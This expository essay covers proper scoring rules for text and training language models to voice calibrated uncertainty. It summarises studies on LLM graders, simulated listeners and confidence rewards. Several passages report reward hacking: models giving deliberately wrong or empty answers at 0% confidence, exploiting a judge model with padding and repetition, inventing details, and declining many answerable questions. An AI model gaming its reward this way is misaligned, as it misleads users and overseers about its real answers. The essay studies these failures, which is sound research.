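Suppose a student reviews a proof by induction and writes that the hypothesis is correct but the base case fails. She doesn't mention the induction step. With the Brier score, her review might be graded like this:

| Point | Prior | Student's review | Number entered | Instructor's verdict | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
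| Hypothesis | 50% | correct | 100% | correct | 0 |
| Base case | 75% | wrong | 0% | wrong | 0 |
| Induction step | 25% | not mentioned | 25% | wrong | 0.0625 |

Her average loss is about 0.02, compared with 0.29 for a blank review. If she added that the induction step is wrong without checking, her expected loss on this point would be 0.25, higher than the 0.19 for leaving it out, even though the step is usually wrong.

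The separate readings in step 3 also prevent the hindsight problem that let a commentator's "distinct possibility" score better than an honest numerical forecast, because the model has to interpret the student's review before comparing it with the truth.

### When the model misreads

If the model reads every review correctly, a student maximizes her expected score by writing what she believes, because the underlying score is proper. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also states two guarantees from Wu and Hartline for a model that makes mistakes.

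A student who knows nothing about a homework beyond the priors can't expect to score better by bluffing than by admitting it, however badly the model interprets her text. Whatever she writes, the model enters some number for each point, and if she believes the prior, no number has a lower expected loss than the prior. This holds even if the list of points is badly chosen, though the score is then less useful.

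The other guarantee covers students who do know something. According to the theorem, honesty is still their best policy if the model misreads a statement less than half the time. This holds for the score Wu and Hartline tested, a "V-shaped" score that depends only on whether the student's number is above or below the prior. When the score is expressed as a loss, silence on a point always gives a loss of 0.5. If the prior is 50%, a correct statement gives a loss of 0 and an incorrect one gives a loss of 1. A student who knows the answer therefore has an expected loss of 0.4 if the model reverses her statement 40% of the time, which is less than the 0.5 for silence.

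Lu and colleagues don't limit the theorem to that score, but under the Brier score the model has to read more accurately. Suppose the student is sure that a point is correct. If she says so and the model reverses her statement with probability e, her expected loss is e. If she says nothing, it is (1 − prior)². With a prior of 50%, she should speak only if the model reverses fewer than 25% of statements, and with a prior of 90%, fewer than 1%. Under the log score, any chance of a reversal makes her expected loss infinite, so she should never state a point she is sure of.

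### Why not just ask for a grade?

A simpler method would be to show a language model both reviews and ask for a mark out of ten. Lu and colleagues warn that invented comments may then raise a student's expected mark. Suppose the model adds a mark for each comment that matches the instructor's and ignores the rest. An invented complaint about the induction step has a 75% chance of earning the student a mark and no chance of losing the student one. To discourage the guess, the model would have to deduct more than three marks for a mismatch. In the example above, the Brier score's penalty for a wrong guess is seven times its reward for a right one, both measured against saying nothing.

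A proper score may still have little to do with what instructors value. Giving everyone the same mark, for instance, is proper but useless. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for the proper score closest to instructors' own marks. For each point, their program chooses six numbers, which are the marks for calling the point correct, calling it wrong or leaving it out when the instructor considers it correct, and the same three when the instructor considers it wrong. It minimizes the squared difference from the instructor's marks while keeping honesty optimal on every point.

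The data were 516 reviews from two undergraduate algorithms classes, which the instructors had marked from 0 to 10.

| Score | Average squared error | Correlation with instructors' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted proper score | 1.73 | 0.72 |
| Same mark for everyone | 3.74 | – |
| V-shaped score, averaged over points | 9.54 | 0.29 |
| V-shaped score on the student's most promising point | 18.36 | 0.21 |

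The correlations are the fairer comparison, because Lu and colleagues didn't adjust the V-shaped scores to the instructors' scale. Some of the fitted score's numbers may also reflect chance, because each assignment has its own points and only about 23 reviews.

Fitting can also weaken the incentive to be honest. On one assignment, what a student wrote about certain points, such as whether the details of part A were clear, barely changed the fitted score. The score is still proper on those points, but a student gains almost nothing by checking them.

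### Can rewriting raise the score?

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested how easily writers can game automatic grades. They altered texts from seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Some changes removed information, for example by deleting every other sentence, and should have lowered the score. Others added useless material, such as filler or more extreme claims, and shouldn't have raised it.

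They asked four language models for grades directly and also tested measures based on *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one text tells you about another. Rewriting a review without learning more about the paper can't increase the true mutual information between that review and an independent one. But a program can only estimate this quantity, so a rewrite could still raise the score if the estimate is inaccurate.

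Their best new measure splits the reference text into separate statements and uses a model to check whether the candidate text supports each one. It then does the same with references for unrelated tasks and subtracts the result. If a review supports 75% of the statements in another review of the same paper and 10% of those in reviews of other papers, it scores 0.65. Generic praise scores low because it fits every paper about equally well.

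| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Failed to penalize lost information (of 37 tests) | Rewarded empty changes (of 30 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grades from four models | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |
| Mutual information from word probabilities | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Mutual information from whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Mutual information from statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

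Direct grades usually agreed best with people but were by far the easiest to inflate. All four graders were small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, so stronger ones might do better. Xu and colleagues didn't include ElicitationGPT or the fitted proper score in these tests.

The closest test of invented comments used superficial reviews, which a model wrote from limited information such as a paper's abstract. For papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, the statement measure scored these reviews significantly lower than the originals, but none of the four graders did. On one set of student peer reviews, all four graders penalized the superficial versions. On medical questions, three of the four scored superficial answers about one standard deviation higher than the originals.

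Xu and colleagues tested a change especially relevant to forecasts by having a model turn plain claims into hedged ones, such as "the method is effective" into "the method may have some merit". All four graders scored the hedged versions higher on all five datasets used for this test. Making the claims more extreme also raised scores in 19 of 20 comparisons, so the graders were probably responding more to the new versions' smoother writing than to how confident the claims sounded.

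The statement measure never gave the hedged versions significantly higher scores, but it lowered their scores only slightly, by at most 0.19 standard deviations. The measure depends only on whether a text supports a statement, and a hedged claim can still count as support. That may be acceptable for a book summary, but it makes the measure poorly suited to forecasts, where the difference between "will" and "might" can be most of the content.

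### When a hedge has several correct readings

The guarantee for a model that reads without error assumes that each text has a correct reading. That is true of "the base case fails" but not of "the base case is probably fine." Lu and colleagues mention that a system could read "likely correct" as 70%, but then assume that every student is certain or knows only the prior. They assume this because the reviews in their data either stated a firm view on each point or gave no information about it, which is true of few forecasts.

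Reducing hedges to these categories changes what the score rewards. Suppose the prior that the base case is correct is 50%, and a student who is 70% sure of it writes that it is "probably fine".

| How the model treats "probably fine" | Expected Brier loss | Expected V-shaped loss |
|---|---|---|
| As "correct" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| As no opinion | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| As 70% | 0.21 | 0.30 |

If the model can enter only 0%, 100% or the prior, the Brier score encourages the forecaster to leave out the comment when she is less than 75% sure and to call the base case correct when she is more sure. The V-shaped score encourages her to call it correct once she is more than 50% sure. Neither score gives her a reason to tell the reader about her doubts.

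Letting the model enter any number would help, but someone would still have to decide which number is right. If 60%, 70% and 85% are all defensible readings of "probably", a model that picks any of them hasn't made an error, and a better model couldn't remove the ambiguity. If the model converts "probably" to 85%, a forecaster who thinks the chance is 70% and would ordinarily say "probably" has a reason to look for another phrase.

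The protection against bluffing still holds, because it doesn't depend on the model reading forecasts correctly. The guarantee for informed forecasters is weaker than the original one. If a forecaster believes p and the model reads her ordinary wording as r, the difference adds (r − p)² to her expected Brier loss. Changing her words can reduce her expected loss by at most the average of this amount over the model's readings. If she believes 70% and the model reads "probably" as 60%, 70% or 85% equally often, the most she can gain is about 0.011 per forecast. Lu and colleagues call a score *approximately proper* if the possible gain from misreporting has a known limit. The log score has no such limit unless the scorer restricts how extreme the readings can be.

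The size of the limit depends on how close the readings are to what forecasters believe, and nobody can measure that without asking them for numbers. The system could instead show the forecaster the number it took from her text and let her correct it before the outcome is known. The full guarantee would then apply again, but to her number, and her text would only explain it.

### Free answers with a stated probability

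Another approach is to leave the answer in words and ask for the probability as a number. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained language models on about 52,000 questions that other models had generated from news articles published up to April 2025. A later question, made the same way, was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives its best answer and the probability that this answer is right. A second model checks whether the answer means the same as the true one, so "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" counts as "Geoffrey Hinton".

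An ordinary Brier score wouldn't work here. A forecaster could name someone with no chance of becoming prime minister, give that answer a probability of 0%, and have a perfect loss of zero. The researchers' version effectively subtracts 1 from the loss when the answer is right. If the answer has probability p of being right and the forecaster states q, her expected loss is

p((1 − q)² − 1) + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² − p².

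A forecaster does best by choosing the answer she thinks most likely and stating her actual probability for it (q = p). Her other guesses don't affect the score. Someone who gives one candidate 40% and another 35% gets the same score as someone who gives the first candidate 40% and has no idea who else might win. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that treating every other answer as having zero probability is "technically incorrect", and leave scoring several guesses to future work.

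The score also gives little reason to attempt hard questions, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right improves the expected score by only 0.01 compared with giving up. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. The researchers then added a reward of 1 for a correct answer, which raised the expected benefit of a 10% guess from 0.01 to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The added reward doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. On 302 later questions, the final model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier-style score than OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

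The second model can still misread answers when it compares them. The matching models that Chandak and colleagues used for training and testing agreed on about 97% of answers, and both were at least 95% accurate in manual checks. Suppose a matcher wrongly rejects 5% of right answers and wrongly accepts 5% of wrong ones. The best probability to state is then the chance that the matcher will accept the answer, which is 86% for an answer that is 90% likely to be right and about 7% for one that is 2% likely to be right.

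Short answers in a fixed format leave less room for dispute. The Ukraine question asked for a full name, so a forecaster couldn't improve her odds by naming a party instead of a person.

### Why longer forecasts are harder

Chandak and colleagues leave out long-form forecasts because they think it is unclear how to grade them. Adapting the method in *ElicitationGPT*, a model could grade an essay about a war, for example, by listing the events at issue, reading a probability for each from the essay, and applying a proper score. But an essay about the future has no ready source for that list, unlike the homework reviews in *ElicitationGPT*.

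If the model takes its list of events to score from later news reports, the list will mostly contain events that happened, and a forecaster scored only on those does best to call everything certain. If the model takes the list from the essay itself, as people did when they graded Kurzweil's old predictions, the writer can pad the essay with safe claims. An honest 50% forecast has a loss of 0.25, but adding nine claims that are each 99% likely lowers the writer's expected average loss to about 0.03. The safest source is someone who writes the questions in advance without seeing the essay, as in a forecasting tournament.

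The model would also have to handle conditional forecasts. "If the talks resume, a ceasefire is likely" doesn't give a probability for a ceasefire unless the writer also says how likely the talks are to resume. If the model supplies its own estimate, the score partly measures the model's forecast instead of the writer's.

The system also needs a prior for every event the essay doesn't mention. For homework reviews, the prior can come from the many students who complete the same assignment, but there may be no comparable set of wars. If the scorer enters 50% for an event that usually happens 5% of the time, a writer who knows only the usual frequency can lower her expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.05 by stating that frequency. The protection against bluffing depends on the scorer's prior matching what an uninformed writer would believe.

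## What happens when a model is trained on its listeners' forecasts?

The systems in the previous section had to decide what number a forecaster's words stood for. A trainer can avoid that decision by asking a listener who has read the text how likely the event is, then scoring the listener's answer. If a language model wrote the text, training can adjust its wording so that readers make better forecasts. As with a forecaster scored by her client's readings, the best wording is whatever leads the listener to the model's own probability, even if another phrase would better fit a codebook or ordinary usage.

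### Calibrating the listener

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this idea for paragraphs that make many claims. They call a model linguistically calibrated for a listener if that listener's forecasts are calibrated after reading its text. A model can be calibrated for a doctor but not for her patient, because they may read the same paragraph differently.

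Calibrated forecasts help the listener make decisions. If his probabilities are calibrated for every possible answer, he can predict how much he will lose on average by acting on them, and he can't do better by acting as if he faced different losses. If only his confidence in his top answer is calibrated, this is guaranteed only for choices between giving that answer and saying "I don't know" at a fixed loss.

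The method trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, in four steps:

1. Turn questions into writing tasks. The researchers took trivia questions with known answers and had a language model convert each one into a request for a paragraph about its subject.
2. Teach the model to express doubt. For each of 10,000 requests, Llama wrote eight paragraphs, and Anthropic's Claude 2 summarized them, basing its statements of confidence on how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight named the same band, the summary might give that band a 75% chance. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly.
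3. Build a simulated listener. Claude read Llama's paragraphs and forecast the answers to the original questions, with instructions to ignore what it already knew. Two smaller models learned to imitate it. One lists the answers that a paragraph offers, and the other assigns a probability to each.
4. Train on the listener's forecasts. Llama wrote paragraphs for another 40,000 questions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it according to the log score of the simulated listener's forecast.

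The log score alone would not have been enough in the last step, because the simulated listener judges each answer separately and its probabilities needn't add up to 100%. If a paragraph led it to give 100% to both of two rival answers, the log loss would be zero whichever was right. Band and colleagues therefore add a penalty of λ times the gap between the total probability and 1. With λ = 0.5, giving 100% to both answers would still produce a total loss of only 0.5, compared with an average of 0.611 for an honest 70% and 30%. They prove that the score is strictly proper when λ is greater than 1, and they used 5.

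Another penalty keeps the model near its starting point. It grows as the model writes more paragraphs that it would rarely have written after step 2. This is a standard precaution against the model learning to write strange texts that score well only because the simulated listener misjudges them.

### Did people make better forecasts?

The table shows the average gap between listeners' confidence in their top answer and how often that answer was right. The comparison model was also trained with reinforcement learning, but its reward depended only on whether its answers were correct.

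| Test and listener | Trained for accuracy | After learning from summaries | After training on the listener | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated | 37 points | 17 points | 11 points | 65% |
| Trivia, people | 40 points | 16 points | 12 points | 60% |
| Science exams, simulated | 44 points | 31 points | 21 points | 57% |
| Biomedical questions, simulated | 62 points | 39 points | 34 points | 39% |
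| Biographies, simulated | 60 points | 30 points | 27 points | 47% |

Most of the improvement came from learning to express doubt at all. The comparison model rarely did, and the simulated tests counted it as 100% confident, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy equaled its error rate. Training on the listener's forecasts then reduced the gap further in every test, without making the answers less accurate.

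The human test covered about 1,000 trivia questions, and its results were close to those with the simulated listener. That is encouraging because no people took part in the reinforcement learning. The trained model used a wide range of confidence levels, so it hadn't closed the gap just by stating its average accuracy every time.

For the biographies, Claude split each text into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. It took percentages at face value and interpreted hedges using a kind of codebook, a table from an older human study in which "likely" means 75% and "possible" means 30%. The final model's claims were also more accurate than the comparison model's (47% against 40%), but Band and colleagues attribute an earlier part of that gain to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

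The researchers trained the model on the log score but didn't use it to evaluate the results. Both people and the simulated listener sometimes assigned the right answer a probability of zero, which would have made the average loss infinite.

### Training for acceptance

A listener often has to decide whether to rely on an answer, and may never assign it a probability. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models on such decisions. A speaker model answered 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model, Mistral-7B, acted as the listener, reading each response and giving a probability of accepting it. Its instructions began "Pretend you know nothing about the world" and told it to judge only how confident the response sounded. The researchers also blanked out the answer, because the listener otherwise tended to accept answers it would have given.

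The researchers counted a response as accepted if the listener's probability was above 0.66, the median in the training data. They ranked accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as equally good, rejecting a right answer as worse, and accepting a wrong answer as worst. The speaker was trained on about 14,000 pairs of responses with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred response in each pair.

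Putting numbers on the ranking shows what it can elicit. Here higher is better:

| Answer | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the speaker believes its answer has probability p of being right. If it sounds sure enough for the listener to accept, it expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If it sounds doubtful and the listener rejects, it expects 1 − p. Sounding sure is better when

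2p − 1 > 1 − p, or p > 2/3.

A speaker therefore does best by getting its answer accepted whether it is 70% or 99% sure, and it gains nothing by revealing which. Accepting a wrong answer scores 2 points worse than rejecting it, and rejecting a right answer scores 1 point worse than accepting it. The penalties at a single codebook boundary of 67% are in the same ratio.

The threshold of two thirds comes from the numbers chosen here, and its closeness to the listener's cutoff of 0.66 is a coincidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues specify only the order of the outcomes. Any numbers in that order put the threshold above 50%, but the order doesn't determine how far above.

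The ranking also has a loophole like the one Chandak and colleagues had to close in their forecasting score. A speaker can give an answer that is certainly wrong, sound doubtful, and get the full 1 point when the listener rejects it, while a confident answer with a 90% chance of being right averages 0.8. In a fifth of the training pairs, the model learned to prefer a rejected wrong answer to a rejected right one.

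The trained models don't seem to have used this loophole. When Mistral-7B gave an answer, it was right 60% of the time after training, compared with 59% before. But it declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1%, although the training data contained no refusals. The original model had been right on about a third of the questions that the trained one declined. Giving those answers with 33% confidence would have told the listener more than saying "I don't know".

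For the human test, five people played a trivia game with the model as their teammate and accepted or rejected its answers. The researchers left out questions that a participant knew the answer to.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. The game gave one point for each correct decision, deducted one point for accepting a wrong answer, and deducted half a point for rejecting a right one. Under those rules, the total would have risen from 6 to 33.5 points. With only five participants, the results could partly reflect their personal habits.

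The game's instructions also didn't quite match its scoring. Under the scoring, accepting an answer was worthwhile only if it was more than 57% likely to be right, but participants were told to reject answers that were less than 50% likely to be right.

### What the guarantee covers

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* relies on a theorem that the score is best when the listener's forecast matches the true probabilities. The theorem applies only to the listener whose forecasts are scored, on the questions in the training data. Even there, it assumes that some text could lead the listener to any forecast the model might need to elicit.

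A paragraph can't name every possible answer. Suppose the model is 60% sure that a song is by the band Alt-J and has no idea who else it might be. By definition, the simulated listener gives no probability to answers that the paragraph doesn't mention. To avoid infinite losses, the researchers count a right answer's probability as at least 1 in 10,000, so a missing right answer costs 9.21. The model's expected losses are:

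| Model writes | Log loss if Alt-J is right, times 0.6 | Log loss if it isn't, times 0.4 | Penalty for not totaling 100% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60% Alt-J" | 0.31 | 3.68 | 2.00 | 5.99 |
| "certainly Alt-J" | 0 | 3.68 | 0 | 3.68 |

The model scores better by claiming certainty that the right answer is among those it can name, dividing 100% among them even if they are only 60% likely to include it. The scorer could fix this by adding "any other answer" as an option and giving it the remaining probability. The trained model still expressed many levels of confidence, so this incentive clearly didn't dominate its behavior, but it may have contributed to the remaining overconfidence.

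The penalty for moving away from the starting model can also prevent training from producing an honest model. Consider a model that believes 70% and can write either "70%" or "90%". Under the log score, its expected loss is 0.154 higher if it writes "90%". With the penalty weight of 0.1 that Band and colleagues chose, ideal training would multiply the odds of writing "70%" instead of "90%" by e^(0.154/0.1), or about 4.7. If the model originally wrote "90%" nine times as often as "70%", it would still write it about twice as often after training. A smaller penalty would let the model become more honest, but would also let it exploit the simulated listener's mistakes more.

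Training on a fixed set of questions may also have made the model overconfident on new ones. A trivia question has a fixed answer, so a model gets the best possible score by knowing the answer and stating it with certainty. The model wrote roughly 19 paragraphs for each of the 40,000 training questions and may have memorized some of the answers. If it did, the training would have rewarded it for sounding sure, and that confidence might have carried over to new questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 points on new trivia questions and 34 on biomedical ones, although the larger gap could also be because the biomedical questions were harder.

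### Real listeners

People may not read a paragraph as the simulated listener does. On the final model's paragraphs, crowdworkers' confidence correlated at 0.89 with other crowdworkers' but at only 0.63 with Claude's. The 0.89 comes from a small sample, but the difference suggests that people shared readings that differed from Claude's.

The selection of crowdworkers probably made the human test easier to pass. Band and colleagues started with 117 candidates, kept the 15 who did best on unambiguous examples, and later removed five whose judgments agreed poorly with Claude's. Some of those five may have been careless, but the same check could remove attentive people who read the text differently. The remaining workers were told to take the paragraphs literally.

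Many of the model's statements also gave percentages, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". People and models are likely to interpret those the same way, so the test can't show whether the method would work for hedges. Band and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying how closely people and models agree on ambiguous expressions.

Tao and colleagues compared models' ratings of how confident hedged answers sounded with people's average ratings. GPT-5's typical error was about 13.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A small model trained on human ratings reduced the error to about 7 points, and it runs quickly enough to serve as a listener during training. Both figures probably understate the error, because the researchers had discarded about three quarters of the original human ratings, mainly for being too far from the average for their level of confidence. A listener trained on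 averages would also miss the loss that arises when people read the same words differently.

Another difference is that real listeners combine the text with what they already believe. Both methods told their simulated listeners to ignore their own knowledge, and both human tests tried to exclude it too. This isolates the effect of the text but leaves out how people combine it with their beliefs.

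Suppose a doctor and a model have both seen the same scan, which raises the probability of a disease from 50% to 75%. The model writes a paragraph that would lead a simulated listener who hasn't seen the scan to say 75%. If the doctor mistakes the paragraph for independent evidence, she will multiply her odds of 3 to 1 by the model's 3 to 1 and arrive at 9 to 1, or 90%, which would be correct if the evidence were independent. The paragraph is perfectly calibrated for the simulated listener, but it adds 0.0225 to the doctor's expected Brier loss.

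People also notice how a model hedges from one answer to the next. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI partner's choices. When the researchers added hedges to all the wrong choices and no others, acceptance of wrong choices fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right ones didn't change significantly. When the hedges instead followed the AI's own uncertainty, some wrong choices went unhedged, and people accepted those 62% of the time, compared with 56% when the AI never hedged. The increase is small and may be due to chance, but it makes sense if people who have seen a partner hedge take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. A simulated listener that reads each answer in isolation can't respond this way.

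### Tone and invented detail

A listener who doesn't know the answer may judge a reply by its tone or level of detail. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues wanted to calibrate these signals as well as explicit hedges. They found that models' answers often included invented memories as support, such as having seen a film "on the big screen". Before training, one Mistral-7B answer expressed confidence about the date of the attack on Pearl Harbor based on a supposed memory of reading about it in school.

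After training, the model hedged more when it was wrong and gave more details when it was right. Its tone also became more authoritative. For example, its reason for dating the attack to December was "Pearl Harbor. Duh." If a model sounds like this only when it is right, listeners can learn something useful from its tone, just as they can from an unusual word once they know what it means. The researchers admit that people may find such a model annoying to work with.

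Invented details are a more serious problem. The score depends only on the final answer, and the simulated listener can't check anything else. If a false detail makes a correct answer more persuasive, including it raises the model's score, even though it leaves the listener with a false belief. The method of Band and colleagues has a similar gap, because each training paragraph is tested with only one question. To discourage false details, a trainer could ask about several randomly chosen claims in each text, including incidental ones.

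### Can a model exploit a simulated listener?

Both methods keep the listener fixed while the speaker learns, which prevents the pair from developing a private code. But the speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's mistakes. If a simulated listener reads an odd phrase as 70% and people read it as 40%, a model whose forecast is 70% can get the best possible expected score by using that phrase, while misleading people by 30 percentage points.

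The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from a different task. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained to continue conversations as a person would, with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, as the judge. The models learned to raise their scores by writing very long replies, repeating recent lines word for word, asking needless questions or putting several alternative replies in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, the models learned others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that wasn't used as the judge in training.

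Putting alternatives in parentheses resembles the pundit's trick of using a phrase that can fit any outcome. A forecaster could name several answers and hope that the listener gives each a high probability. The listener can't do this because the probabilities must add up to 100%, but could still misread the forecast in other ways.

Band and colleagues also encountered what they call reward hacking, which they reduced by adding a constant to every reward. They don't describe what the model had been doing. Adding a constant can't change which paragraph has the best expected score, so the problem may have come from the training procedure rather than the listener's readings.

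The main reply to these worries is that the benefits carried over to people. The human and simulated results for Llama's trivia paragraphs nearly matched, and human listeners accepted far fewer of Mistral's wrong answers after it was trained. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* offers support from picture games, in which people understood the trained models' shorthand and responded faster.

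These tests show that modest training against a simulated listener can help real ones, but they provide less evidence about stronger training. LACIE's models trained for at most 250 steps, Band's model was penalized for changing too much, and the tests used ordinary outputs rather than texts chosen because people and the simulated listener disagreed on them. A better check would be to keep training, collect forecasts from fresh groups of people at regular intervals, and stop when the people's scores worsen while the simulated listener's continue to improve. Scoring some texts with a second model not used in training would be cheaper, but it would miss any mistakes that model shares with the simulated listener.

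### What later methods changed

Both methods date from 2024, and far more capable models have since replaced the ones they trained. Later work has mostly kept the goal of honest wording but trained models without a listener.

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also train models to express confidence in long answers, but have them add a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They object that confidence statements within the text, as in Band's method, are hard for other software to process. Their reward compares the score with the result of a fact-check, so it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the sentence.

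*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) still uses hedging words but fixes their meanings in advance. The method estimates a model's confidence by sampling repeated answers, then chooses a hedge using the average human readings that Vogel and colleagues compiled. The model learns to imitate the resulting sentences. This training has no simulated listener for the model to exploit, but the hedges are clear only to the extent that the averages match how the model's readers interpret them.

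Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model's confidence separately from its wording. They first use reinforcement learning to make the model's numerical confidence in each sentence match how consistently it gives the same answer. A second model then rewrites the text with suitable hedges for the intended audience and style. A developer can therefore change the wording for a new audience without repeating the expensive training. Keeping the wording out of reinforcement learning also helps keep it varied, since such training tends to make models repeat a few successful phrases.

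In their human evaluation, people judged qualities such as naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context, and on average preferred the hedged text to the strongest competing method's text 96% of the time. Unlike Band's human test, these ratings didn't measure what probabilities readers took from the text.

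## Can training bypass the listener?

A simulated listener helps in training only to the extent that it reads text the way people do. Developers have tried two ways to train without one. Some have the model state its confidence as a number, then score that number once they know whether the answer was right. Others ask the model the same question many times and compare its hedges with how often its answers agree.

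### Scoring a stated number

Developers usually train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns no more than a mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a proper score to this reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence level q, and receives

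correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here higher is better.

The correctness term closes a loophole that Chandak and colleagues also had to close, in which a model gives a deliberately wrong answer, states a confidence of 0% and has a perfect Brier score. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Reward | Best answer, stating 60% | Deliberately wrong answer, stating 0% |
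|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier loss | −0.24 | 0 |
| Minus the log loss | −0.67 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the Brier loss | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the log loss | −0.07 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues' reward is Chandak and colleagues' score with the sign reversed, so the model again does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the actual probability that it is right.

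The log version fails because its penalties have no limit. Suppose the model is only 1% sure of an answer that turns out to be right. The Brier loss is 0.98, which is less than the 1 point for correctness. The log loss is 4.6, so the model would have done better to be wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that, for any proper score, the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the extra loss from being right instead of wrong, at every confidence level. For the Brier score that extra loss is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1.

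Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, calculate when the faulty rewards favor wrong answers. With correctness minus the log loss, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than the model's best answer whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With correctness minus twice the Brier loss, the threshold is 50%. Shrinking the log loss to about a fifth lowers its threshold to roughly 1.3%, and also restricting the stated confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5% removes the incentive.

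### A reward for users with different thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward from the needs of people who use the answers. Suppose a user wants to see an answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold t. The developer gives the model a reward of 1 for showing a right answer, −1 for showing a wrong one, and 2t − 1 for withholding it. If the answer has probability p of being right, showing it has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for withholding it if and only if p is above t.

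Now let the model state a confidence q, and show its answer to every user whose threshold is below q. If the users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is

- 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
- −q² for a wrong answer.

This is correctness minus the Brier loss. Like the charges at a codebook's boundaries, it adds up the consequences of many yes-or-no decisions.

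Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct method, telling the model a different threshold for each question and rewarding it accordingly. The model withheld answers about equally often whatever the threshold, and sometimes did so even when the instructions allowed any risk. Having the model state one number and applying the thresholds afterwards worked much better.

### Results with stated numbers

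Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the remaining text often left the answer uncertain. The gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Gap | Accuracy, six other datasets | Gap |
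|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 53 points | 53% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63% | 37 points | 54% | 46 points |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63% | 7 points | 54% | 24 points |
| Correctness minus the Brier loss | 62% | 3 points | 56% | 21 points |

The new reward almost eliminated the gap on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it halved the gap to 21 points, which is still a large error. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in the conflicting answers often added up to more than 100%.

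Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the instructions, which told the model to analyze its doubts before stating a number. Giving the same instructions to the model trained only for correctness reduced its gap by just 3 points, from 37 to 34.

A model can also have a small average gap by coincidence. The model trained only for correctness gave 85–100% confidence on nearly everything. This made it look well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions, where every method was right about 90% of the time.

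### Models that learn to be wrong

Models have exploited this loophole in training. When Damani and colleagues continued training a model on the Brier loss alone, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. They then tested correctness minus the log loss on a guessing game, in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, while a version that used the Brier loss instead of the log loss guessed right 34% of the time. On the multi-paragraph questions, though, the log version didn't learn to do this, and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

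Tan and colleagues found the same behavior on ordinary questions. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with different rewards. The first three columns are for questions like those in Damani and colleagues' experiment, and the last is for a separate set of math problems.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Math, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
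| Correctness minus the Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
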